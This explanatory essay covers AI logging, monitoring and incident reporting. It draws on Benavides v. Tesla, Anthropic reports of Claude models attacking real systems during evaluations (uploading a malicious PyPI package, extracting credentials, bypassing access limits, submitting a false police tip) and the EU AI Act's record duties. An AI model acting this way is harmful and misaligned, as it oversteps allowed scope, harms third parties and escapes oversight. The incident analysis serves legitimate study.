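In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs initially could not get crash data that Tesla held. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Florida while its driver was reaching for his phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Years later, a forensic expert working for them recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and the data turned out to be on Tesla's servers.

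Tesla's lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden anything. In August 2025 a federal jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict does not show how much the dispute over data influenced the jury, but arguing about its own records in front of them can't have helped Tesla. An engineering team can reduce this risk by keeping an index of what each upload contains and where it is stored, and by suspending deletion as soon as somebody is hurt. It can also store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, in a separate place so that anyone can later check that the file is the original.

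Records are also of little use if nobody looks at them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not start searching its stored transcripts until 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. By the next day it had found three cases in 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

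So the evidence had been available for up to three months, and finding it took about a day. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A simple form of monitoring would have been an alarm on any connection to a public internet address, since the exercises were supposed to have no such connections.

The first search also missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August, and they included a fourth incident from January. It then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The company found no further cases as bad as the four it knew about.

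Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. This explanation relied largely on the models' written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced them. In September the company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, and it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

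The new explanation rests partly on a kind of replay that Anthropic calls resampling. Researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing the evidence it sees, and check whether its actions change. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The researchers picked a point just before the model committed to this plan and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. Its stated belief therefore probably did not drive the attack.

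Reminders had more effect. When the researchers inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the message came three turns earlier, the model stopped in 40%. An engineer could use this result by repeating the limits throughout a long task, even without knowing exactly what happens inside the model.

These replays have limits, because another Claude model invented the outside systems' replies and each replay began from a transcript in which the model had often already misbehaved. They also show how little a single run can establish. In one incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped, and Anthropic called this encouraging in July. When the researchers replayed the episode, the model continued the attack in most versions, which suggests that the original record, though accurate,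 showed a lucky outcome.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less severe cases in which Claude acted on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

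On 18 July, during a test that involved making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in one of the forms on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Landymore gives the latter date as 8 October.

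No one at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 days of the delay, which lasted about 81 days. The police called the time taken to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". They could confirm the submission because the website had kept it, although it was marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. But they had no reason to suspect that a machine had written it, so only Anthropic's records could connect the tip to a model. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

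### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has four provisions on this for high-risk systems:

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the logs under its control |
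| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. It sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. That minimum includes the time of each use and the input that produced a match. Article 12 does not list what a credit model must record about each decision, so a lender could comply with a log without enough detail to replay a decision.

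The words "under its control" also leave a gap when a vendor runs the model, because the vendor may hold the prompts and outputs while the lender holds the thresholds and overrides. Neither can then reconstruct a refusal alone. The contract should specify who stores what, for how long, and how quickly the other party can get it. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

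The six-month minimum is short. An incident that happens in January and comes to light in August, like Anthropic's fourth, is already more than six months old. Other law may override the minimum. In the US, Regulation B makes lenders keep consumer credit applications and the information they used to assess them for 25 months, and applicants can generally sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for five years.

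Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Counting one applicant's loan twice would probably not qualify, but a model that unlawfully rejected female applicants might. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

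These deadlines do little about slow detection because they start only when a company becomes aware of the incident. If Article 73 had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic's notice would have met the 15-day limit, despite the 72 days that came before.

The article also requires the provider to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers usually want to fix or roll back a faulty model immediately, but they should first save a complete copy of the model, code, settings and logs so that stopping the harm doesn't destroy the evidence.

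The logging duties for credit scoring are postponed to December 2027. Article 73 has not been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect before then either, by the same reasoning the Commission applied to the right to an explanation.

### What it costs to keep the records

Storing these records is cheap. If a record of one credit decision takes 20 kilobytes, a million decisions take 20 gigabytes. A record of an agent's run, with its documents and tool replies, might take 2 megabytes, so a million runs take 2 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the lender in the earlier example would pay 40 cents a month for the decisions and $40 for the agent runs. At a million runs a year, keeping three copies of five years of agent runs would cost about $600 a month, or $7,200 a year, compared with the $250,000 a year that the lender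 spends on explanations.

Searching the records can cost far more. If a language model can review a transcript for 2 cents, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would cost $184,000, and reviewing all 481 million would cost $9.6 million. This is a good reason to store searchable fields, such as the addresses an agent contacted, separately from the full text.

Privacy is a stronger argument for keeping less. The lender's records contain the income, debts and missed payments of everyone who applied, and the GDPR allows it to keep personal data only as long as it needs them. It could delete the copies of payslips and bank statements once the main period for complaints has passed, and keep the figures it took from them. It could then still replay the model, but nobody could check whether the figures were right.

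Strict limits on access can work better than early deletion, but they also slow investigations, as Anthropic found in 2025. One compromise is to let engineers open a file when the person concerned has complained and agreed to the access, and to require a second employee's approval in all other cases.

Agent logs pose another security risk because they may contain passwords. In one of the hacking incidents, Claude extracted credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data, and a full transcript of such a run could contain both. Anthropic published a redacted transcript of the PyPI incident but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Teams should encrypt these logs and remove credentials that an investigator won't need.

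Detailed records can help the other side, as lawyers may worry. The record of the double-counted loan would prove that the lender was wrong. But the lender would also need records to show that a refusal was right, and under the EU's product liability rules a court can presume a defect if a legally required log is missing. Deleting records after a complaint arrives is the most dangerous course, because a judge may infer that they were damaging. The lender is safer if it sets deletion dates in advance, follows them, and suspends them for any file in dispute.
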